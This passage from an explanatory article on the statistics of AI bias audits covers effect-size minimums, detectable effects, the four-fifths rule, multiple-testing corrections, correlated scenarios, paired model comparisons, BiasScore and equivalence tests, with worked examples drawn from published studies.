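The 55:45 minimum changes nothing when there are few images, because only a split well beyond 55:45 can then be significant. With many images, it stops the share of scenarios counted from rising toward 76%. The share settles at about 38% because the 60:40 scenarios always count and the 55:45 scenarios, which lie on the boundary, count half the time. A stricter auditor could require the whole confidence interval to lie beyond 55:45, and the 55:45 scenarios would then rarely count.

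Requiring a minimum effect doesn't solve the problem of repeated answers. One target of Bosnjakovic's passages is "false balance", or presenting lopsided evidence as evenly matched. Meta's models averaged 1.67 on it and OpenAI's 1.32, with a d of 0.425, well above the minimum. But Meta's average comes from three models that scored 2.23, 1.44 and 1.34. Without the first, the small Llama 3.1 8B, the average would be about 1.39, and most of the difference from OpenAI would disappear. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the p-values are too optimistic for this reason, and publishes results for individual models so that readers can check.

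Cohen's d also depends on what the auditor averages before calculating it. Elbouanani and colleagues scale their scores so that the spread between politicians on any one sentence is 1. On this scale, female politicians scored 0.075 on average and male politicians −0.019, a gap of 0.094. For a single sentence, that is a d of roughly 0.09, which they would call negligible. They instead divide the gap by the much smaller spread between politicians' averages and report a d of 0.989, which they would call large. Both figures are correct, but 0.09 describes how much gender matters in a single answer, while 0.989 describes how consistently the models favor women over many answers.

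A minimum d of 0.2 can therefore be strict in one audit and lenient in another. A minimum in percentage points is easier to apply across studies. For single yes-or-no answers with a rate near 50%, a d of 0.2 is a gap of ten percentage points.

Publishing effect sizes also lets readers check claims based on statistical significance. Elbouanani and colleagues report in their abstract that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduces bias. Their averages are 0.432 without it and 0.346 with it, and the effect size (d) is 0.086, which is negligible by their own threshold. They list the same two averages for a different comparison but give a d of 0.434, so one of these entries may be a mistake.

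### Stating the smallest difference an audit could find

An auditor can also publish the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that the test would flag with a given power, usually 80%. Readers can then see how large a difference a result of "no significant difference" rules out.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of seven models that made decisions about job, loan and university applications. A language model proposed attributes that might influence the decisions, such as gender or a formal tone. For each attribute, it rewrote each application in two versions that differed in that attribute. The researchers looked at the pairs in which the audited model accepted one version and rejected the other. They counted an attribute as a hidden bias if the model favored one side of it in significantly more of these pairs than the other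 side, and rarely cited the attribute as a reason.

If D is the fraction of pairs with different decisions and n the number of pairs, the minimum detectable effect is approximately

(z + 0.84) × √(D/n)

where z is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.29 for 0.001, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. This reproduces the figures that Arcuschin and colleagues give for a D of 20%:

| Pairs | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 |
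|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the smallest detectable difference. The researchers used significance thresholds of around 0.001 because they tested many attributes, and they estimated that the smallest difference they could usually detect was 4 to 5 points.

Yet the 52 biases they detected average only 3.4 points and range from 1.5 to 6.0. A test can detect differences below its minimum, but it does so less than 80% of the time. The minimum is also lower when fewer pairs get different decisions. With a D of 5%, the lowest rate they observed, the minimum would be about 2.4 points for 1,500 pairs. Still, the audit probably missed other biases of a similar size.

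Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their strict tests suppress borderline cases. That is reasonable for the number of biases but not for their size, because when power is low, a small difference is most likely to pass the test if chance has made it look bigger. The published gaps may therefore be somewhat too large.

The published confidence intervals look too wide. Only 35 of the 52 exclude zero, although all 52 results passed a much stricter test. The paper probably used a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, with a p-value of about one in a million. That corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 2.2 to 5.2 points, but the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0.

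Because samples are easy to generate, an auditor can keep adding prompts and stop as soon as the result is significant, but this produces too many false flags. With five equally spaced checks at a threshold of 0.05, the auditor would flag a model that treats the groups alike about 14% of the time. To avoid this, Arcuschin and colleagues tested in stages but made the early thresholds far stricter. If the final threshold is 0.001, stopping after a quarter of the data requires a p-value below about 5 in 100 billion.

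Arcuschin and colleagues set no minimum size for a bias. A rule like Bosnjakovic's would discard all 52 unless acceptance rates were below about 10% or above about 90%. They argue that even a 3-point effect changes about 30 decisions per 1,000 applications. This is a strong argument for a low minimum in hiring or lending, where each decision matters to someone, but a weaker one for a question such as whether a stranger looks peaceful. An auditor should choose a minimum to suit the use before seeing the results.

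### The four-fifths rule

US employment practice has long used the four-fifths rule to set a minimum size for the difference. Federal agencies generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio is 67%, so the procedure fails the rule.

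In the invented audit of five jobs at the start, with 100 answers per name, the four-fifths rule flags the engineer (0.67), the sales manager (0.75) and the nurse (0.63). The accountant (0.82) and the designer (0.96) pass. A significance test at the 0.05 level flags the same three jobs, but this agreement depends on the sample size. With 10,000 answers per name, the designer's rates of 52% and 50% would differ significantly (p = 0.005) and still pass the rule.

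With small samples the rule has the opposite problem, because it ignores chance. If a model says "yes" half the time to both groups, the observed ratio will be below 0.8 nearly half the time with 20 answers per group, and about 11% of the time with 100. But under the guidelines that contain the rule, larger differences may not count when the numbers are small and the result isn't statistically significant, and smaller ones may count when they matter both statistically and in practice.

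The ratio also depends on how common selection is. The average gap of 3.4 points in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues would break the rule only if the favored group's acceptance rate was below 17%. The ratio depends, too, on which answer the auditor counts. Gemma's scores for "loving" rather than "cold" were 0.43 with the filter and 0.34 without it, a ratio of 0.79, which fails the rule. If the auditor counts "cold" instead, the scores are 0.57 and 0.66, a ratio of 0.86, which passes. In hiring it is clear which outcome is favorable, but many scenarios in model audits have no clearly favorable outcome.

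The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC said that rescinding the guidelines wouldn't change how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

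Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't change the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they interpret. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's provisions on disparate impact, or practices that create unfair barriers for a group, also cover AI hiring tools. The Justice Department now reads those provisions much more narrowly. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that they prohibit only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). On that reading, a low ratio of selection rates would not be enough to establish a violation, whatever the sample size.

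## Running many tests at once and comparing models

If an auditor runs 91 independent tests on a model with no bias, the expected number of false flags is about 0.9 at a threshold of 0.01 (91 × 0.01) and about 4.6 at 0.05 (91 × 0.05). The chance of at least one false flag is 60% at 0.01 and 99% at 0.05.

### When false flags matter

False flags matter most when the share of flagged scenarios is low. Suppose an auditor flags 7 of 91 scenarios (8%). At a threshold of 0.05, a model with no bias would produce seven or more flags in about 17% of audits, so the result is weak evidence of any bias. At 0.01, that would happen in fewer than one audit in 10,000, so the result is strong evidence of some bias, although one of the seven flags could easily be false.

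Gulati and colleagues flagged 534 of 637 results (84%) as significant at a threshold of 0.01. False positives hardly affect a share that large. Even if no model had any bias, 637 tests would produce about 6.4 false positives on average. The actual number is probably nearer one, because only a scenario without a real difference can produce a false positive, and just 103 results weren't significant.

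A share can also be roughly right while many of the individual flags are wrong. A simulation in statistics lecture notes from the University of Helsinki runs 1,000 tests, 100 of which have a real effect. Given the simulation's effect size and sample size, a test has about an 89% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 level. An average run therefore flags 89 real effects and 45 false ones. The flagged share is 13%, not far from the true 10%, but a third of the flags are false.

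### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Multiple-testing corrections make individual flags more trustworthy. The table applies three common ones to Pixtral's 12 job pairs with a racial stereotype, at a threshold of 0.05. The p-values follow from the H values that Gulati and colleagues published for the two-group test. Each correction sets its own limit for the p-value.

| Rank | Job pair | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
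|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bus driver or aircraft pilot | 0.0001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | Landscaper or animal trainer | 0.0019 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | Landscaper or postal service clerk | 0.0047 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | Cleaner or security guard | 0.0050 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | Manicurist or animal trainer | 0.0120 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | Construction worker or aircraft pilot | 0.0278 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
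| 7 | Bus driver or manicurist | 0.085 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 8–12 | The other five pairs | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.0042 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.033 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, six pairs are significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Only two pairs remain significant at that threshold. The chance of one or more false flags can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most 12 × 0.05/12, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

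The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the fifth p-value, 0.0120, is above 0.05/8, so Holm flags four pairs. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer pairs, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction compares the p-value at rank k with a limit of k × 0.05/12, then flags every pair up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.0208 and the sixth is above its limit of 0.0250, so the correction flags five pairs. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false flags among all flags. Storey (2002) considers protection against even a single false flag "much too strict" in many situations, especially with many tests. That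 seems right for a fairness audit, since a few mistakes among 80 flags would barely change the conclusion.

Pixtral's share for these 12 pairs is therefore 50%, 17%, 33% or 42%, depending on the correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg result also depends on the other scenarios in the audit. If the auditor added three scenarios with tiny p-values, the limit for the pair "construction worker or aircraft pilot" would rise to 9 × 0.05/15, or 0.03. The pair would then be significant even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

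The next table shows the total flags across all seven models, with two of the corrections applied to each model separately at the study's threshold of 0.01.

| Results | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty filter, 33 trait pairs | 214 of 231 | 214 of 231 | 208 of 231 |
| Race, 12 job pairs | 30 of 84 | 24 of 84 | 18 of 84 |

For the beauty filter, the correction changes little or nothing. For race, Bonferroni removes 12 of the 30 flags, although 84 tests at 0.01 should produce fewer than one false flag on average. Double counting faces makes these p-values too small, but even if it doubled every H, the tests would produce only about six false flags. Bonferroni therefore probably removes more real differences than false ones. It suits an auditor who wants to claim that a model shows one particular stereotype, but it is a poor way to estimate how common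 stereotypes are.

### Storey's estimate

Readers often take the share of significant scenarios to mean the fraction of scenarios in which the model really treats the groups differently. Storey's estimate comes closer to that. It relies on the fact that when there is no real difference, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Real differences tend to produce small p-values, so most of the large ones come from scenarios without a difference. The auditor picks a cut-off, λ (lambda), and calculates

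estimated fraction without a difference = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × number of tests)

Of the 84 results for racial job stereotypes, 18 have a p-value above 0.5. Scenarios without a real difference should have a p-value above 0.5 half the time, so probably about 36 of the 84 scenarios, or 43%, have no real difference. The other 57% would have one, compared with the 36% that were significant. For the trait pairs, only one of the 230 defined p-values is above 0.5, so the estimated share with a real difference is about 99%, compared with the 92.6% that were significant.

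According to the University of Helsinki, λ should be high enough that few real effects lie above it, but low enough to leave plenty of p-values above it to count. For the racial results, the estimate is 48% with a λ of 0.2 and 64% with a λ of 0.8. The 57% estimate also has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if the tests are independent.

Small differences sometimes produce large p-values, which makes Storey's estimate too low. Double counting makes it too high. If double counting doubled every H, halving the published H values would lower the estimate from 57% to about 31%. The estimate also doesn't identify which scenarios have a real difference or measure its size, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one.

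### What auditors do in practice

Gulati and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction only for their intersectional tests, such as whether the beauty filter matters more for women than for men. They don't correct the tests they use to calculate the shares of scenarios with significant bias. Omitting the correction is harmless for attractiveness but matters more for the racial job stereotypes.

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six embedding models of a kind used to match candidates with jobs. One of the two benchmarks, StereoSet, has sentences about professions, race, gender and religion, each with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical completion. Yadav measured which completion each model placed closer to the original sentence. Six of the resulting 24 tests were significant at 0.05, without a correction for multiple testing. If none of the models had a preference,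 we would expect 1.2 significant results, so at least some of the six probably reflect real preferences.

Yadav acknowledges that some results could be false and gives more weight to whether the models lean in the same direction. This check is reasonable but not strong. On race, five of the six models leaned toward the stereotype, but if each model's direction were a coin flip, at least five of six would agree about 22% of the time. The models also aren't independent, because five belong to the same family and all six were tested on the same sentences.

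*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots give different advice to different users. The researchers sent three models the same requests in Spanish, covering nine domains such as employment, health and travel. They introduced the user by a Chilean name that suggested high or low social status. They then compared the wording of the responses and measured features such as length, sentiment and hedging.

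The study applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the words within each comparison, but didn't correct across domains, models and measures. Twelve measures, nine domains and three models allow up to 324 tests of social status, apart from the word comparisons. About 16 of 324 would be expected to be significant at 0.05 even if names had no effect.

Abeliuk and colleagues focus on employment, where the effects were largest. Choosing a domain after seeing the results makes its p-values look stronger than they are. However, GPT-4o mini's more positive tone toward high-status names and Qwen-2.5's more positive tone toward low-status names were both significant at the 0.001 level. Chance alone would produce only about 0.3 results that strong in 324 tests, so these differences are probably real. They are not necessarily due to status, because each combination of gender and status had only one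 first name (the men's names were Byron and Agustín).

The researchers call patterns across domains descriptive and recommend a hierarchical correction for future audits. In one version, the auditor first tests whether each domain shows any difference, then tests individual measures only in the domains that do. This suits audits with natural categories, because a domain with no effects adds only one test.

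Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the individual p-values are wrong. Abeliuk and colleagues had language models rate how helpful each response was. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that testing such ratings directly produces too many false positives, and recommends using a sample of human ratings to correct for the judge's bias. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if its squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2. The helpfulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.423, or 0.18 when squared.

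### Correlated scenarios

The calculations above mostly assume that the tests are independent, but many scenarios are closely related. Gulati and colleagues asked whether each person was a doctor or a nurse, and whether the same person was a surgeon or a surgical technologist. All seven models showed a significant gender difference on both questions. If the choice of photos happened to produce a false flag on one question, it could easily produce one on the other.

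Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false flags, which is still 91 × alpha, but it makes the actual number vary more from audit to audit. In *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, Owen (2005) made this point about genetic studies, where researchers run very many related tests on few samples.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 91 scenarios are really 13 questions, each in seven versions that always give the same result. At a threshold of 0.05, a model with no bias would still average 4.6 false flags per audit. But about half of all audits would have no false flags, and about 14% would have at least 14 (15% of the scenarios). If the 91 scenarios were independent, only about one in 6,000 audits would have 14 or more false flags.

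A simple confidence interval for the share is therefore too narrow. If s is the share and r the average correlation between the results of two scenarios, the standard error is approximately

√(s(1 − s)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r))

When r is zero, this is the usual binomial formula. Gemma's share for race was 53.8% (49 of 91 scenarios), which gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 64% if r is zero. If r were only 0.05, the interval would be 30% to 78%, because the 91 scenarios would contain about as much information as 17 independent ones.

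An auditor with the raw answers can allow for correlation without knowing r. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the people in the photos, keeping each person's answers to all the questions together, and reruns every test. Repeating this many times gives the range of false flags to expect when the groups don't differ. For a confidence interval, the auditor can sort the scenarios into sets of related questions and resample whole sets instead of single scenarios.

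Correlation also affects the tests that Gulati and colleagues did correct for multiple comparisons. Their intersectional tests treat the 91 scenarios as independent observations, so the p-values are probably too small. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests, but not for related observations within a test.

### Comparing two models' shares

For attractiveness, DeepSeek has the highest share of flagged scenarios among the seven models, at 90.1% (82 of 91), and Gemma is second at 89.0% (81 of 91). Because both models faced the same scenarios, the right test is a paired one, the exact version of McNemar's test. It uses only the scenarios in which one model was flagged and the other wasn't. If neither model is more prone to flags, each of these scenarios is equally likely to go either way.

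Pixtral was flagged in all 33 trait pairs and Phi3.5 in 28. Their results differ on five pairs, and only Pixtral was flagged in those. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the gap of 15 percentage points is not significant at 0.05.

Gemma and DeepSeek disagree on two of the trait pairs, with each model flagged on one of them. The subgroup counts show that they disagree on at least nine of the 91 scenarios. For example, Gemma was flagged in all five wealth scenarios and DeepSeek in only three. But their totals differ by one, so the disagreements split as evenly as an odd number can, and the p-value is 1. The two models react to the filter in somewhat different scenarios, but there is no evidence that either is flagged more often in general.

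The largest gap in the study is between DeepSeek, with 82 flagged scenarios, and Phi3.5, with 72. Based on the published counts, the two models could disagree on as few as 12 scenarios, split 11 to 1, or as many as 24, split 17 to 7, so the p-value for the difference is between about 0.006 and 0.06. Seven models make 21 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a p-value below 0.0024. Arawjo considers Bonferroni a poor fit for such comparisons because they use the same items and are therefore strongly dependent. Even so, the study's ranking of models by share has little statistical support.

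Yadav's other benchmark shows how much a proper paired comparison matters. It contains biographies of men and women in 28 professions and scores each model on how similarly it represents the two genders in each profession. Yadav first compared two models using up to 290 million pairs of biographies per profession, as if they were independent. The p-value was close to zero for a difference of just 0.0046.

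Yadav then compared the models by profession instead. A model trained by knowledge distillation (learning to imitate another model's output) represented men and women less alike than the original model did. All 28 professions' scores moved in the same direction, which gave the smallest p-value possible with 28 professions, 2/2²⁸, or about seven in a billion. Despite the tiny p-value, the result wasn't stable when Yadav adjusted for overall differences in how the models arrange texts, and in some cases it reversed.

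### Significant against not significant

Comparing models by their flags can also mislead because, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out, the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, gives the example of two independent experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Only the first looks convincing, but the effects are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. They differ by 1.5, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4, so the gap is entirely consistent with chance.

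Similarly, in the study by Gulati and colleagues, the beauty filter raised the average score for "peaceful" rather than "controversial" by 0.02 in both Gemma and Phi3.5. Only Gemma's result was significant at the 0.01 level, so the scenario counts as a difference between the models.

In Yadav's results for gender stereotypes, the distilled model scored 0.0132, which was significant. A model that had the same starting point but was trained by binary classification scored 0.0142, which wasn't. A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that distillation led to more gender stereotyping, although the other model had the higher score.

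A better method is to estimate the difference between the models directly. Arawjo recommends comparing models in pairs on the same items and reporting a confidence interval for the difference. The published averages allow this for Gemma and DeepSeek on the 33 trait pairs, where each model has 31 flags. The filter raised the score for the positive trait by an average of 17.9 percentage points in Gemma and 13.5 in DeepSeek. The difference is 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.1 and a p-value of about 0.02.

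The filter therefore seems to affect Gemma more strongly, even though the two models have the same number of flags. The evidence is only moderate, because this is one of 21 possible comparisons and the interval treats related traits as independent.

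## Other scoring rules and what they report instead

Counting the share of scenarios with statistically significant bias means assuming that a model treats groups alike until the data show a difference. Researchers at Meta built a score on the opposite assumption.

### BiasScore

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) had language models complete sentences about different groups, such as one beginning "The woman worked as". A classifier labeled each completion as negative or not, where "negative" meant toxic in some datasets and disrespectful in others. The background rate is the share of negative completions in a whole dataset.

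For each subgroup, the researchers resampled the labels 10,000 times to get a 95% bootstrap interval for its rate of negative output. The subgroup counts against the model if the upper end of the interval is above the background rate:

BiasScore = (number of subgroups whose upper end is above the background rate) / (number of subgroups)

These scores are from four models that are now only of historical interest. The number of subgroups can be worked out from the increments in the published percentages.

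| Dataset | Subgroups | GPT-2 XL | OPT-175B | BlenderBot 3 (175B) | BLOOM (7.1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 25 | 72.0% | 84.0% | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| ToxiGen | 14 | 71.4% | 57.1% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| AdvPromptSet | 24 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Regard | 6 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| HolisticBias | 774 | 66.8% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Overall | 843 | 67.3% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 64.2% |

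Regard has only six subgroups, and BLOOM leads OPT-175B there by one subgroup. The overall score weights each dataset by its number of subgroups, so 92% of it comes from HolisticBias, which uses the descriptors that Smith and colleagues collected.

A model can hardly reach zero, which Esiobu and colleagues call the ideal score. Regard's background rate is the average of its six subgroups' rates, so they can't all be below it. A model that treated every group exactly alike would score worst, at about 97% with plenty of prompts, because the upper end of a 95% interval is above the true rate about 97.5% of the time.

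The eight made-up words in HolisticBias, such as "blicket", show how little evidence the score requires. For the small model OPT-1.3B, the score counts seven of the eight (87.5%) as badly treated, compared with 80.9% for the dataset as a whole. But even "fitch", the word with the most negative output, has an interval of 24.7% to 35.9%, which includes the background rate of 30.1%. Under a significance test, none of these words would count as treated worse than average.

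### What happens when data are scarce

A significance count would instead use the lower end of the same interval, and count a group only if that end is above the background rate. The table compares the two rules for a background rate of 20%. One invented group has a true rate of 15%, so the model treats it better than average, and the other has a true rate of 25%.

| Prompts about the group | BiasScore counts the group at 15% | A significance test flags the group at 25% |
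|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% of the time | 2% |
| 100 | 65% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 96% |

Scarce data make a model look biased under BiasScore and fair under a count of significant results. With ten prompts, for example, BiasScore usually counts a group as a case of bias even when the model treats it well, while the significance test nearly always misses a group that the model treats badly.

The exception is when all ten continuations are harmless. Resampling them can only produce harmless ones, so the interval shrinks to zero and the group passes on almost no evidence. This accounts for the 20% of cases in which BiasScore doesn't count the group with a 15% rate of harmful continuations.

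Many of the HolisticBias intervals move in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests only ten prompts per group. The interval for "an addict" under GPT-2 XL runs from 50% to 100%.

Sample size may also explain why a method for reducing bias raised one model's BiasScore. Esiobu and colleagues applied self-debiasing to BlenderBot 3. On AdvPromptSet, the average rate of toxic output fell from 29.0% to 26.0%, but the BiasScore rose from 75.0% to 83.3%. They interpret such increases as a sign that the altered model penalizes other subgroups. However, to save time they ran some of these tests on a tenth of the prompts. The interval for prompts about Muslims, the worst-treated group both before and after, widened from 1.5 to 4.6 points, which is about what a sample one tenth the size would produce. Wider intervals alone would push more subgroups over the threshold, so the higher score is poor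 evidence that self-debiasing made the model less fair.

### Who has to prove what

Choosing between these rules means choosing a null hypothesis, which determines who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to a legal presumption. If the null hypothesis is that a system complies with the law, the auditor must find evidence that it doesn't, while under the opposite null hypothesis the company must find evidence that it does. New York City's Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software but doesn't specify the null hypothesis.

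*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) calls the two approaches the optimist's and the pessimist's. Suppose a model must be right at least 70% of the time for every group. For one group of 50 people it is right 65% of the time, with a margin of error of 11 points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 76%. The optimist calls the model fair to this group because its accuracy could be above 70%, while the pessimist doesn't because it could be below.

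Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that a fairness metric shouldn't discourage people from collecting data. The share of significant scenarios does badly by that standard, because a developer can lower it by running fewer prompts. Under the pessimist's rule, a developer with a fair model has a reason to run more prompts. This helps small groups most, and they are often the ones an audit should protect. But a fair model can fail under this rule only because nobody has tested it enough.

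### Equivalence tests

BiasScore has no margin, so a group exactly at the background rate nearly always counts against the model. An equivalence test adds a margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) traces the method to drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two products work alike, not just that a study found no difference.

The auditor chooses a margin, such as five percentage points, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that the gap between the groups is +5 points or more, and the other that it is −5 points or less. If both p-values are below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the gap is smaller than five points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

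In the invented audit of five jobs, the model said "yes" to 52% of designers with a man's name and 50% of those with a woman's. Here is what the two kinds of test would conclude if those rates stayed the same as the sample grew:

| Answers per name | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference at 0.05? | Equivalent within 5 points? | Tightest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.6 to 13.6 | no | not shown | 13.6 |
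| 1,000 | −1.7 to 5.7 | no | not shown | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | no | yes | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 | yes | yes | 3.2 |

With 100 answers, the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 13 points. A significance count would treat this scenario the same as the one with 2,000 answers, where the data show that the gap is small. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reading such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. With 10,000 answers, one test shows that there is a gap and the other shows that it is smaller than five points, so the two results don't conflict.

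Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true rates are both 50%, an auditor needs about 1,700 answers per name for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five percentage points. A minimum-effect rule needs less data because it only discards small differences that a test has already flagged, but it doesn't establish that the unflagged differences are small.

The result also depends on the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it in advance, at the smallest effect that would matter. An auditor who can't justify a particular margin can instead report the tightest one that the data support, as in the last column of the table. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, uses this approach. For a gap between two groups, the calculation is

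tightest margin = size of the gap + 1.645 × standard error

This takes the choice of margin away from the auditor, but a reader still has to decide whether 4.6 points is small enough.

Huang and Hooker add a third verdict to pass and fail, "insufficient information", so that a system nobody has tested enough is not confused with one that fails. They apply their method to price quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, testing, among other things, whether a factor in the price stands in for race. With the usual formula, this effect was statistically significant for none of the companies, because the formula treats two analyses of the same prices as independent and so overstates the uncertainty. With the formula corrected, the effect was significant for all 34 but large enough to exceed their threshold for only 16. The share of companies with a significant result is therefore 0% or 100% depending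 on the formula, and neither figure shows that the effect is substantial in about half of them. The data cover zip codes rather than individual customers, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

### One risk score for a hiring system

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) also sort their results into three categories, but then combine them into a single number. Their tool audits software that ranks job applicants, and most of the team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

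Language models write neutral résumés and then nine other versions of each, which add a combination of signals about sex, origin, age, place of residence, languages and disability. One version, for example, describes an older woman with a disability. The example audit ranks 100 candidates for each of five jobs and calculates nine metrics for every version:

| Metric | Pass | Investigate |
|---|---|---|
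| Average change in match score | up to 0.02 | up to 0.05 |
| Average change in rank, divided by shortlist length | up to 0.50 | up to 0.70 |
| Candidates who enter or leave the shortlist | up to 5% | up to 10% |
| Share of the neutral shortlist that stays on it | at least 80% | at least 70% |
| That share, divided by the share for the neutral version | at least 0.80 | at least 0.70 |
| Share of qualified candidates near the top | at least 80% | at least 70% |
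| Ranking quality (nDCG) | at least 0.80 | at least 0.75 |
| Gap in selection of qualified candidates | up to 0.10 | up to 0.15 |
| Larger of the gaps for qualified and unqualified candidates | up to 0.10 | up to 0.15 |

Anything worse is a fail. A fail counts three times as much as an "investigate":

risk score = (3 × fails + investigates) / (3 × total results)

The tool labels a score below 15% low risk and a score of 30% or more high risk. With the neutral version included, the example has 90 results: no fails, 4 investigates and 86 passes. The score is 4/270, or 1.5%.

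That number doesn't show what the four warnings are about. Three concern ranking quality, and one of those is for the neutral résumés, so it can't indicate bias. The fourth is for the older woman with a disability, whose résumés moved by an average of 5.3 places.

A low total score can also hide a severe problem for one group. If the system failed all nine metrics for one version and passed everything else, the score would be 27/270, or 10%, which is still low risk. It would have to fail every metric for three versions to be labeled high risk.

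The metrics also overlap. The neutral shortlist always retains 100% of itself, so the fourth and fifth metrics are the same number. The third can be calculated from either. With ten places for 100 candidates, each candidate who leaves the shortlist is replaced by another, so keeping 84% of the shortlist means that 3.2% of candidates enter or leave it. These three metrics therefore count the same change in the shortlist three times.

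A penalty on a whole group shows up in only one metric, because the tool ranks the résumés in each version only against each other. If the software lowered the match score of everyone except the neutral candidates by 0.06, the order within each version would stay the same, and only the first metric would fail. Ranking quality would be borderline for all ten versions, as it already is for the neutral one. Nine fails and ten investigates give a score of 13.7%, or low risk. In a real pool of applicants, where everyone competes for the same shortlist, the same penalty could push many of the penalized candidates off it.

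A pass isn't evidence of equal treatment in the sense of an equivalence test, because the categories ignore confidence intervals. Keeping 42 of 50 shortlist places (84%) is a pass, but a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 72% to 92%. Under Huang and Hooker's three verdicts, this result would probably count as insufficient information.

Yashwant and colleagues argue against relying on any single aggregate score, and their report shows each metric with its interval and p-value. They also require auditors to fix the thresholds before seeing the results. A busy manager may still read only the banner at the top of the report.

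### Bias as a sample size

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn the dependence on sample size into a measure. They ask how many samples a test would need to detect the difference between two groups. The more it needs, the less biased the system is. If a classifier's error rates for the groups are e₁ and e₂, the number needed from each group is approximately

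N = ½ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (arcsin√e₁ − arcsin√e₂))²

where z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the power. Their examples use values of about 1.64 and 1.28, which correspond to a one-sided test at 0.05 with 90% power. For error rates of 10% and 20%, N is 213.

The formula doesn't include the number of samples an auditor collects, so collecting more doesn't automatically make a system look worse. Changing the threshold or the power multiplies every N by the same factor, so the order of the systems stays the same. The share of significant scenarios, by contrast, can rise just because the auditor collected more samples, and changing the threshold can change how it ranks the systems.

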